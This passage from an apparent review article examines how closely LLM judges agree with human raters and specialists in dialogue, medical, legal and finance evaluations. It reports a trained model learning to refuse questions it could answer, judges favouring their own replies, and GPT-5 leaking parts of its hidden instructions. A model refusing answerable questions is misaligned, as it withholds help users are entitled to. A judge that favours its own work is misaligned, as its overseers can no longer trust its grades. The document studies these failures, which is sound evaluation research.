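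Results are more mixed in *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. A simulated user reports a software problem in a sentence or two, and the agent has to ask for the rest. Gemma 4 31B rated each dialogue from 1 to 3 for naturalness and for coherence. People rated 360 of the dialogues on the same scales, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and agent design. Weighted kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence, again without a human baseline.

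In *T1-BENCH*, Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model judge agrees with human raters. Their chatbots handle customer requests such as booking a flight, a hotel and a restaurant in one conversation. The judge, Gemma 4 26B, saw the dialogue and the chatbot's database searches and bookings, and rated helpfulness and coherence from 1 to 5. Six people with graduate degrees in science or engineering rated 60 of the conversations. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the average human rating was 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.46 for coherence. Winata and colleagues call this "moderate yet reliable" agreement and conclude that the judge can stand in for human raters.

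Their own human baseline gives reason to doubt that conclusion. Krippendorff's alpha among the six people was 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.69 for coherence. If alpha is roughly the average correlation r between two raters, the correlation between one rater and the average of k others is

√k × r / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 5, this gives about 0.77 for helpfulness and 0.79 for coherence, so one person would have predicted the other five much better than the judge did. Sixty conversations are a small sample, but even the top of the 95% interval around the judge's 0.46 (roughly 0.2 to 0.65) is below 0.79.

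The table lists these results and those of Züfle and colleagues on recorded conversations between strangers. The rows use different measures, so a row with a higher number does not always show better agreement.

| Study | Judge | What people rated | Agreement with people | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | GPT-4 | Pairs of two-turn conversations, about 3,000 votes | 85% without ties, 66% with ties | 81–82% without ties, 63–67% with ties |
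| Zheng and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | Pairs of single replies, about 3,000 votes | 87% without ties, 64% with ties | None |
| Bavaresco and colleagues, Switchboard and DailyDialog | GPT-4o | Replies in human conversations | Rank correlation 0.66 and 0.69 | 0.80 and 0.79 |
| Bavaresco and colleagues, Topical Chat and Persona Chat | GPT-4o | Chatbot replies, four graded qualities | Rank correlation 0.26 and 0.22 | 0.56 and 0.61 |
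| Kim and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Staying in role, 100 conversations | 89.3% with the majority | 77–88% between two experts |
| *MultiTalk* | Gemma 4 31B | Contributions to group conversations, 100 samples | Rank correlation 0.90 | None |
| King and Flanigan | Gemma 4 31B | 360 dialogues with coding agents | Weighted kappa 0.70 (naturalness), 0.51 (coherence) | None |
| Winata and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 60 customer service conversations | Rank correlation 0.53 (helpfulness), 0.46 (coherence) | Alpha 0.66 and 0.69 |
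| Züfle and colleagues | Best of several fairly small models | Very successful against very unsuccessful conversations | 91.0% | None, as the speakers rated their own conversations |

### The quality that the judge rates

Judges agree with people more closely on narrow questions that the transcript answers directly. King and Flanigan provide the clearest comparison because their three measurements come from the same kind of dialogue. GPT-5-mini labelled whether each message from the agent asked the user for information, and its kappa with human labels was 0.87. Gemma 4 31B's kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The judges were different models, and weighted kappa differs slightly from ordinary kappa, but the order of the three figures is what one would expect from the questions.

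Naturalness was fairly easy to rate in these dialogues because the worst failures were blatant. GPT-5 sometimes sent the user parts of its hidden instructions. Devstral, a smaller coding model, never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of its dialogues. For coherence, the judge had to decide whether each message followed from the previous ones and whether the conversation as a whole moved towards a solution. This included whether the agent had asked for the details it needed, which a rater can't judge without some idea of which details were missing.

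A quality can also have the same name in two studies and mean different things. In JUDGE-BENCH, the Mixtral models agreed with people better on coherence than on most other qualities, but in both *Dialogue-SWEBench* and *T1-BENCH*, agreement was lower on coherence than on the other quality. JUDGE-BENCH averages each quality over every dataset that contains it, and its datasets include summaries and other texts as well as dialogue. Judging whether the sentences of a summary fit together is a narrower task than judging whether a long exchange with a coding agent is making useful progress. A developer who reads that judges are "good at coherence" would have to check what the raters were asked.

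Every judge in JUDGE-BENCH had consistently low agreement with human raters on engagingness. People also disagree with each other about what is engaging, which lowers the human baseline, but this doesn't account for all of the gap on the chatbot datasets, where people still agreed with the pooled ratings at 0.56 and 0.61. Bavaresco and colleagues likewise found that how hard a task was for people did not fully explain where the judges did badly.

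### Single conversations and system averages

A judge that is often wrong about single conversations can still rank chatbots well, because random errors tend to cancel out when scores are averaged. Suppose one chatbot's conversations deserve 0.3 points more on average than another's, and the judge's score for each conversation has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Ignoring other differences between conversations, the judge ranks the better chatbot first about 62% of the time with one conversation from each chatbot, and about 95% of the time with 30 from each.

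King and Flanigan measured both kinds of agreement. Their judge ranked systems in the same order as people in all 42 pairs for naturalness and in 84.3% of 51 pairs for coherence, even though weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.51. The 12 systems make 66 pairs, but the calculation includes only the easier ones, for which the human ratings differed significantly. This rule is sensible because nobody knows the correct order of the other pairs, but it may well exclude comparisons between two versions of one chatbot.

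A judge can rank most pairs correctly and still be wrong about which system is best. People gave the highest coherence ratings to GPT-5-mini running King and Flanigan's agent design, but the judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated it equal to or below other agents. The judge ranked 84.3% of 51 pairs correctly, and one misplaced system can account for several of its 8 errors.

The win rates GPT-4 assigned to models on MT-Bench were also close to the human ones, but it gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to decide whether GPT-4 really favoured its own answers. If it did, judging more conversations would not remove the error.

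### The range of quality in the sample

A correlation depends on how much the conversations differ, as well as on how accurate the judge is. If the judge's rating equals the human rating plus an independent random error, then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the human ratings and e is the standard deviation of the error. With an error of 1 point, the correlation is 0.89 if the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, and 0.45 if they have one of 0.5. The judge is equally accurate in both cases.

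This may be part of the reason for the low correlations in *T1-BENCH*. The judge gave 11 of the 12 chatbots an average of at least 4.7 out of 5 for coherence and at least 4.3 for helpfulness. The exception was the small model GPT-OSS-20B, which averaged about 3.4 on both. When most ratings are 5, a few disagreements between 4 and 5 can reorder most of the sample.

But the human raters in *T1-BENCH* agreed fairly well with one another, which would be difficult if the conversations had all been equally good. The judge more likely missed differences that people saw. Its ratings were also far more favourable than the results of the benchmark's task completion test. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.98 for helpfulness, yet its estimated chance of completing a task correctly three times in a row was only 34%. The test requires the same searches and bookings as a reference solution, so a chatbot could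 fail it and still satisfy the customer. Even so, the judge is little help in choosing a chatbot, because it gives nearly all of them 4.9.

The sample in *MultiTalk* may have made agreement with human raters look better than it was. Final scores run from 0 to 100, and the five speech models averaged between 2.5 and 13.2, compared with 68.7 for the human participants they replaced. Two of the models scored below 0.4 on the Chinese conversations. Many contributions must therefore have been at or near the bottom of the scale, where a judge only has to detect that a model said nothing useful.

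Agreement about failures alone can produce a very high rank correlation. If a judge and a human rater both give 0 to the same 50 of 100 samples and rank the other 50 in unrelated orders, Spearman's coefficient is 0.86. *MultiTalk* pools its correlations over five models, some of which hardly worked, and doesn't show how many samples scored 0. These correlations can't establish that the judge distinguished good contributions from mediocre ones, though it may well have done so. Separate correlations for each model, or for the better half of the samples, would be more informative.

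In JUDGE-BENCH, judges agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that the judges are biased towards machine-written text, but the range of quality could also explain the difference in the dialogue datasets. The human-written dialogue includes replies that are obviously out of place, such as one about *The Cosby Show* in a conversation about college sport, while chatbot replies are more often at least on topic. A fair test would use human and machine replies to the same conversations, with the same range of human ratings.

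### Outside raters and participants

Most of these studies use outside raters, who read or listen to conversations they took no part in. Participants may know things the transcript leaves out, such as whether the advice worked or whether they felt patronised, so a judge might agree less with them than with outside raters.

The 2023 data show no sign of this for short exchanges. Chatbot Arena users vote on their own conversations, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as with the outside raters on MT-Bench. The two samples differed in their questions and chatbots, which could hide a small effect. Only the user who held a conversation votes on it, so Chatbot Arena has no human baseline for how well another person could have predicted the vote.

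Longer conversations leave more room for speakers and observers to disagree. Züfle and colleagues used the speakers' own ratings, but their 91.0% figure comes only from the most and least successful conversations. It does not measure how well a judge would distinguish conversations that speakers found fairly good from those they found slightly disappointing.

Among outside raters, expertise may matter as well. In JUDGE-BENCH, every judge correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which language models pick up best. Narayanan found the opposite for news summaries. The difference in JUDGE-BENCH may come from the tasks, because it compares experts on some datasets with non-experts on others, whereas Narayanan's two groups rated the same summaries. Neither result concerns dialogue alone.

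### The age and strength of the judge

The lowest correlations in the table come from GPT-4o, and the 2026 studies mostly report better agreement. This difference could come from the newer judges or from the different tasks, since none of these studies gave an old judge and a new one the same dialogues.

Agreement with human raters spans most of the range even within one model family. Gemma 4 31B agreed very closely with people in *MultiTalk* but only moderately on coherence in *Dialogue-SWEBench*. The smaller Gemma 4 26B also agreed only moderately with people in *T1-BENCH*. The measures differ, but these models were released together, so the judge's age can't explain the spread. The task, the scale and the choice of conversations must account for much of it.

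A stronger judge from the same generation seems to help a little. Kim and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5, which matched the experts' majority on 85.0% of the 140 ratings, compared with 89.3% for Opus 5, a difference of 6 ratings. Opus 5 did better when both partners cooperated (87.5% against 78.8%), and Sonnet 5 was ahead by one rating when one partner digressed. Both judges ranked the three speech models in the same order.

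The judges in *MultiTalk*, *Dialogue-SWEBench* and *T1-BENCH* are fairly small models that anyone can download, which the researchers chose partly so that others could reproduce their results. Their agreement with people may therefore understate what the strongest judges of late 2026 could achieve. The 60 rated conversations in *T1-BENCH* would be a good test of stronger judges, because one person's ratings there should correlate at almost 0.8 with everyone else's, and the current judge is far below that.

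## Agreement with specialists in medicine, mental health and law

Most of the human raters in the studies above were students, crowdworkers or ordinary users. A specialist may notice problems that these raters would miss, such as a diet tip that is dangerous for someone with diabetes. The results on expertise so far conflict, since judges agreed more with non-experts in JUDGE-BENCH but more with experts on Narayanan's news summaries. In medicine, mental health and law, judges often agree well with specialists on narrow questions, but they give higher marks than specialists and overlook some serious errors.

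### Specialists and laypeople on the same answers

For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 requests for advice on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their own field, as did ten laypeople per field. The judge was GPT-4, now long out of date, and it compared single answers, not dialogues.

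| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

Assuming 50% agreement by chance, GPT-4's agreement with laypeople was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.28 with dietitians and 0.20 with psychologists. On the same scale, dietitians' agreement with one another was 0.50 and psychologists' was 0.44, so the specialists also often disagreed among themselves.

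Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments resemble those of laypeople because developers train chat models mostly on laypeople's preferences, since specialists' time is expensive. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The researchers also told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Its agreement with specialists rose by 4 percentage points in both fields, and its agreement with laypeople fell by 4. All eight of GPT-4's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each rate is based on 25 pooled verdicts. If so, the instruction made a net difference of one verdict in each comparison, too little to show that it helps.

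By the same reasoning, the gap between laypeople and specialists is only four or five verdicts in each field. Szymanski and colleagues report that the gap is highly significant (p < 0.0001), but a p-value that low would require treating many ratings of the same 25 requests as independent. The direction of the gap is more convincing than its size because the direction was the same in both fields. Pooling ratings would also have favoured GPT-4, because the specialists' agreement with one another was measured between individuals.

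### What the specialists noticed

In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the specialists and GPT-4 also explained their choices. The most serious difference was that specialists flagged false or harmful advice that GPT-4 did not flag. One dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates, and another to an answer that did not warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had based on "a couple nonspecific symptoms". The psychologist had seen patients arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of themselves after looking up their symptoms online.

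GPT-4 and the specialists also judged clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the specialists wanted plain language and only as much detail as the client could use. One psychologist preferred a short list of common symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry. When GPT-4 acted as a psychologist, its agreement with the real psychologists on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each field had only about ten questions on clarity, so the drop amounts to about three verdicts.

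GPT-4 and the specialists agreed more on the value of an encouraging tone and of advice to see a professional. A reader can check for both in the text of the answer, but has to know that a warning was needed to notice that it is missing.

GPT-4's explanations mostly restated details from the request or the answers, whereas the specialists drew on their knowledge and experience. GPT-4 may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or it may have had it and not used it. Its explanations are imperfect evidence of how it decided, because the researchers asked for them only after it had chosen.

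### Seven qualities of mental health support

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, called MentalAlign-70k. It contains 1,000 messages from people seeking help, with ten replies to each, one from the original dataset and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, giving 70,000 ratings from each judge and 70,000 from the experts. Each conversation is a single message and reply, so the results may not hold for longer ones.

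Four of the qualities (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) make up "cognitive support". The other three (empathy, understanding and helpfulness) make up "affective resonance", the emotional side of a reply. Helpfulness here means how well the reply would reduce the person's distress.

To measure agreement, Badawi and colleagues averaged the ratings of each source of replies over all the conversations. They left out judges' ratings of their own replies and compared nine averages per judge. Their main statistic is the intraclass correlation, which for one judge and the experts is

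ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

B measures how much the nine averages differ from one another, and E measures how much the judge and the experts disagree about those differences. Like a correlation, this version is unaffected if the judge scores everything too high by the same amount.

An ICC based on averages does not measure agreement on single replies, but the correlation for single replies follows from other figures that Badawi and colleagues published:

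r = (h² + j² + d² − MSE) / (2 × h × j)

Here h and j are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's ratings, d is the difference between their means, and MSE is the mean squared difference between their ratings. For Claude's safety ratings, these are 0.724, 0.593, 0.118 and 0.521, which gives a correlation of 0.43. The table shows the range over the four judges, and its last column uses this calculation.

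| Quality | ICC for the nine averages | Judge's mean minus experts' mean | Correlation for single replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
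| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

The judges did best on guidance and informativeness. They ranked chatbots on these two qualities much as the experts did, but they were far less reliable when judging single replies.

On empathy, the judges also ranked the chatbots well but scored them too high. In one published example, a person writes that they have constant negative thoughts and think they are fat. The expert gave seven of the ten replies a 3 for empathy, while GPT-4o gave nine of the ten a 5. A developer could subtract the average difference from the judge's scores, but the ranking is uncertain because it is based on only nine averages. Claude's ICC, for example, is 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

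Safety and relevance, both cognitive qualities, had the lowest ICCs for most of the judges, so ICCs were not consistently higher for cognitive qualities than for emotional ones. Badawi and colleagues suggest that assessing these two may require expertise the judges lack, and conclude that judges cannot yet assess safety reliably without people.

The low ICC for safety is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the chatbots hardly differed in safety. The experts' average ratings for the nine language models ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. All four judges had a smaller E for safety (0.012 to 0.018) than for guidance (0.024 to 0.064). Their ICCs for safety were low because B was tiny, just as a narrow range of scores can make a correlation low.

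The average safety ratings are better evidence that the judges missed problems. On the replies that both rated, the experts averaged 4.72 and o4-mini averaged 4.97. A reply can lose at most 4 points, so the experts must have marked down at least 7% of the replies. Any reply that is marked down loses at least 1 point, so o4-mini marked down at most about 3%. It therefore gave full marks for safety to at least half of the replies that the experts marked down.

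Some of those deductions may have been debatable, and the study has no human baseline to settle this. Badawi and colleagues estimate that the experts needed 5 to 10 minutes per conversation and 80 to 170 hours in total. That is enough time to read each of the 1,000 conversations once, so the three experts probably divided the work. Without overlapping ratings, nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.5 on empathy is much worse than a second expert would achieve.

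### Agreement across healthcare

Reviews of healthcare research report higher agreement between judges and specialists, mostly on narrower tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. They summarised three measures of agreement with experts:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
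| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

These medians cover at most 36 of the 134 studies, and they combine very different tasks. The highest kappa comes from judging the quality of medical images. In one study, a judge that checked 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts 89% of the time. Another study reported 73% agreement for replies in mental health counselling. GPT-4o's ratings of the safety of counselling replies in Chinese had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' ratings. The lowest correlations were mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical texts that the judge had to rate on several qualities, so the overall medians are probably too optimistic for a counselling chatbot.

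Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the specialists' verdicts. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree.

Even a recent judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed much less with human annotators on medical concepts that the researchers had altered. Its kappa was 0.24 on those concepts, compared with 0.78 on ordinary ones. A sample with few errors would not reveal this weakness.

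Many studies check the judge against very few clinicians, or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the human experts who helped to validate the judge in each of 49 studies:

| Number of experts | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

A small panel may be enough for a clear question, such as whether a summary lists the right drug. It is riskier for counselling, because two clinicians may reasonably want different replies, and the judge's score then depends on which of them the researchers recruited. The health benchmark HealthBench, one of the five largest efforts, involved 262 physicians.

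The mistakes that Li and colleagues collected resemble those that the dietitians and psychologists noticed. Judges rewarded fluent text despite factual errors, and treated good organisation as completeness and a confident tone as competence. In a study of diagnosis codes, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled patients' past illnesses, which overstated the performance of the model they were grading. In a medical training exercise, a judge marked leniently until the researchers told it to be stricter, but a stricter judge is not necessarily better at finding the errors that a clinician would penalise.

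### A written law exam

The largest gap between a model judge and specialists in these studies comes from a Polish law exam, which tests written answers instead of dialogue. Candidates for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment in an invented case. An examining committee marks it out of 100, and a candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models write judgments for the 2025 exam. The real committee and GPT-4o both marked them, and GPT-4o's prompt included the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

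Each cell in the table gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Author of the judgment | Use of legal provisions | Analysis of the facts | Language and style | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The committee failed all three judgments, but GPT-4o would have passed them easily and gave them similar marks. The committee scored GPT-4.1's judgment 29 points above Bielik's, while GPT-4o scored it 3 points above Bielik's and rated Claude's higher than both. Subtracting a constant from GPT-4o's marks would not have corrected how it compared the three.

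The disagreement was mainly about the law and the facts. For GPT-4.1's judgment, these two criteria account for 50 points of the 51-point gap between the two totals. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had cited irrelevant rulings and invented a problem that was not in the case. Claude had cited legal articles that do not exist and misinterpreted others. GPT-4o gave both judgments 28 points for their use of legal provisions. It gave Bielik's judgment the same mark, although Bielik had only repeated provisions from the exam question.

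Finding some of the errors did not require legal expertise. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal and lacked a complete header and signatures. The committee gave it 1 point for its construction, and GPT-4o gave it 15. GPT-4o's prompt included the correct legal analysis, so a lack of information cannot fully explain its marks.

Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, which found the faulty reasoning only on closer reading. GPT-4o's scores for language and style were within 1 point of the committee's for both GPT-4.1 and Claude. GPT-4o seems to have graded how much each text resembled a judgment, as a person without legal training might well have done.

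Three answers to one case, marked by a judge model from 2024, cannot establish how well current judge models grade legal writing. The committee also gave only one set of marks, so the study does not show how much its members would have differed marking alone. But ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain a 77-point difference on Bielik's judgment.

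## Judging answers to questions the judge cannot answer

GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it marked the Polish law exam, but most judges of dialogue have less information. Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out what a correct reply would say and compare the candidate's reply with that. If the judge cannot answer the question, it may grade the reply incorrectly.

### From ignorance to a wrong verdict

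In one finance question that Krumdick and colleagues used to test judges, a company leases telephones for two years. It pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023 and $9,000 on 31 March in each of the next two years, and the user asks what expense to record for 2023. Because telephones are low-value items, the company can spread the total rent of $21,000 evenly over 24 months. Nine of those months fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. A judge that lacked this information might calculate the expense as the $3,000 paid that year. It would then reject the right reply and accept a wrong one with the same mistake.

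A judge that strictly compared each reply with its own answer would reject correct replies more often than it accepted wrong ones. Suppose it answers 60% of the questions correctly, its mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's, and, when it is wrong, a fifth of the wrong replies happen to match its answer. It would then reject 40% of correct replies but accept only 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of wrong ones.

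Many judges show the opposite pattern, so they probably do not work this way. A judge sees the candidate's reply before it starts to reason, and if it has no firm answer of its own, it can follow the reply's reasoning or go by how the reply looks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) describes this in models that graded GPT-3.5's answers to physics questions, which were not dialogues. The models typically accepted wrong answers because the answers looked structurally plausible, and giving the models the correct answer exposed the flaw. They typically rejected right answers because the format was not what they expected, and a reference answer did not help with this.

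### Verdicts split by whether the judge knew the answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges grade worse on questions they cannot answer. They used 100 conversations of two questions each. Financial professionals wrote 80 of the conversations, spending about an hour on each question and its reference answer. The other 20 are the maths and reasoning conversations from MT-Bench, with corrected reference answers. Six models replied to every question, and three people graded each of the 1,200 replies as correct, incorrect or unsure. The graders had to mark a reply incorrect if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of replies on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

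Five of the six models then served as judges. Each had also answered every question as a candidate, so the researchers could group its verdicts by whether it had answered the question correctly. GPT-4o, the best candidate on the finance questions, got 68% of them right. The judges assessed answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

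The table shows results for pairwise grading, where every pair contained one correct and one incorrect reply. Each cell gives the judge's kappa with the human graders, first on questions the judge had answered correctly and then on questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
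| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

All five judges agreed with people much less on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. Most of the difficulty lay in not having the answer, since GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had missed rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it was given a human reference answer. Those questions are presumably also harder, and replies to them might be harder for anyone to grade. Every pair has exactly one correct reply, so a lopsided sample cannot explain the lower agreement.

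Pointwise grading gave a similar result. Without a reference, the five judges' kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 on questions they had answered correctly and from 0.03 to 0.18 on the others. With a human reference, the kappas on those other questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81. Krumdick and colleagues repeated the pointwise test with a reworded prompt and found no meaningful difference.

Having a judge answer the question first and use its answer as a reference helps when the answer is right and tends to hurt when it is wrong. GPT-4o's pairwise kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the ones it had missed. Three other judges also did slightly worse on missed questions with their own answer than with none, though these differences are mostly within the margin of error.

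GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.46 in pointwise grading without a reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. A judge may know the final answer and still miss a faulty step, which was enough for the human graders to fail a reply. The split between questions a model could and could not answer is also rough, because it depends on a single reply from each model. A model that was right once may be wrong the next time, and a more careful split would probably show a larger gap in agreement between the two groups.

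The human references may look somewhat better in this study than they are. The graders saw the same references as the judge and had to treat them as correct, so a judge that followed a mistaken reference would still agree with the graders.

### A weak judge with the answer and a strong one without

Krumdick and colleagues report that in pointwise grading, a small judge with human references can do better than a large judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had an overall kappa of 0.63, while GPT-4o had 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answer as the reference. In pairwise grading, the two judges were about equal. On F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.85, while GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no reference and 0.86 with its own answer.

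*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found something similar for exams. With the official answers and any published marking criteria in the prompt, small judges and the most capable ones gave the same scores. Without the official answers, reliability fell sharply, scores rose, and the effort the judge put into each grade mattered again.

For a fixed set of test questions, a developer could therefore pay once for checked answers and then use a cheap judge. This is harder for real conversations, because users ask new questions that have no reference answers.

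### Accepting wrong answers

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no reference answer. The experiments tested the judges' knowledge of a task and the effect of a reference on their verdicts, using open-ended answers in three languages. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on a smaller sample. The 85% is the most extreme result, so it is weak evidence of how often a reference changes a verdict in ordinary use. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them.

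Judges are also generous when they rate replies on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts, with each judge rating one reply at a time. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's proposed explanation is that most replies seem strong in isolation, as the wrong ferry reply does.

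For *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and the same 14 models then checked the feedback. Most of them nearly always agreed with it, whether or not it was right, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET, the research group behind the study. A high Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons between models, did not predict that a model would be good at rejecting bad feedback.

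### Judges grading their own replies

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own replies. Krumdick and colleagues measured it by comparing how often judges passed their own wrong replies with how often they passed other models' wrong replies. On average, judges were more lenient towards their own replies whichever reference they had, and the difference was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as the reference. With a human reference, judges passed fewer wrong replies and rejected fewer right ones, and the difference in leniency narrowed.

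People often attribute self-preference to the familiarity of the writing, but it could also arise because the judge doesn't know the correct answer. A model that gave $3,000 as the lease expense will probably arrive at $3,000 again when it grades that reply. Another model's wrong reply is more likely to contain a different mistake, which the judge has a better chance of noticing. To separate these explanations, researchers could test whether a judge is equally lenient towards other models' replies that make the same mistake it made. Krumdick and colleagues did not make this comparison.

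Self-preference may also explain part of the gap in the table above, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall in kappa from 0.78 to 0.30. A judge that favours its own reply gives the right verdict when that reply is correct and the wrong one when it is not. However, most pairs do not include the judge's own reply. If two of the six replies to a question are right and the judge's is wrong, only two of the eight possible pairings of a right reply with a wrong one include it.

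### What a trained model inherits from its judge

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers, a grader rewards some, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied which of a judge's errors the trained model applies to new questions. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely to accept the answer than reject it.

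The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, four judges accepted between 18% and 55% of wrong answers on one set of questions. Training with such a lenient judge gives a model little incentive to say that it does not know. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with Qwen3.5 9B as the judge, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

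Raising the threshold reduced over-acceptance but also made the judge reject correct answers, and training then taught Llama to refuse questions it could have answered. At a threshold of about 0.98, Qwen3.5 9B accepted just over a third of Llama's answers. Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. It would no longer say that Rome was the capital of the Roman Empire, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

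When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten them. They also showed that the 12 verdicts caused the refusals. They built a grader that copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and then changed only the verdicts on those 12 questions. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

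The judge mostly did know these facts. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but this was below the threshold. On another set of trivia questions, the judge could itself answer between 67% and 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer. The damage came from the judge's slight doubt about a whole category of questions. The strict threshold turned that doubt into rejections, from which the trained model learned a general rule.

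Even without extreme thresholds, a judge can lead a model to refuse questions it can answer. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of the four still led Llama to refuse 38% and 42% of the former-state capitals it knew. Random rejections at the same rate led it to refuse only 4% to 5%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" answers would miss this, so Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

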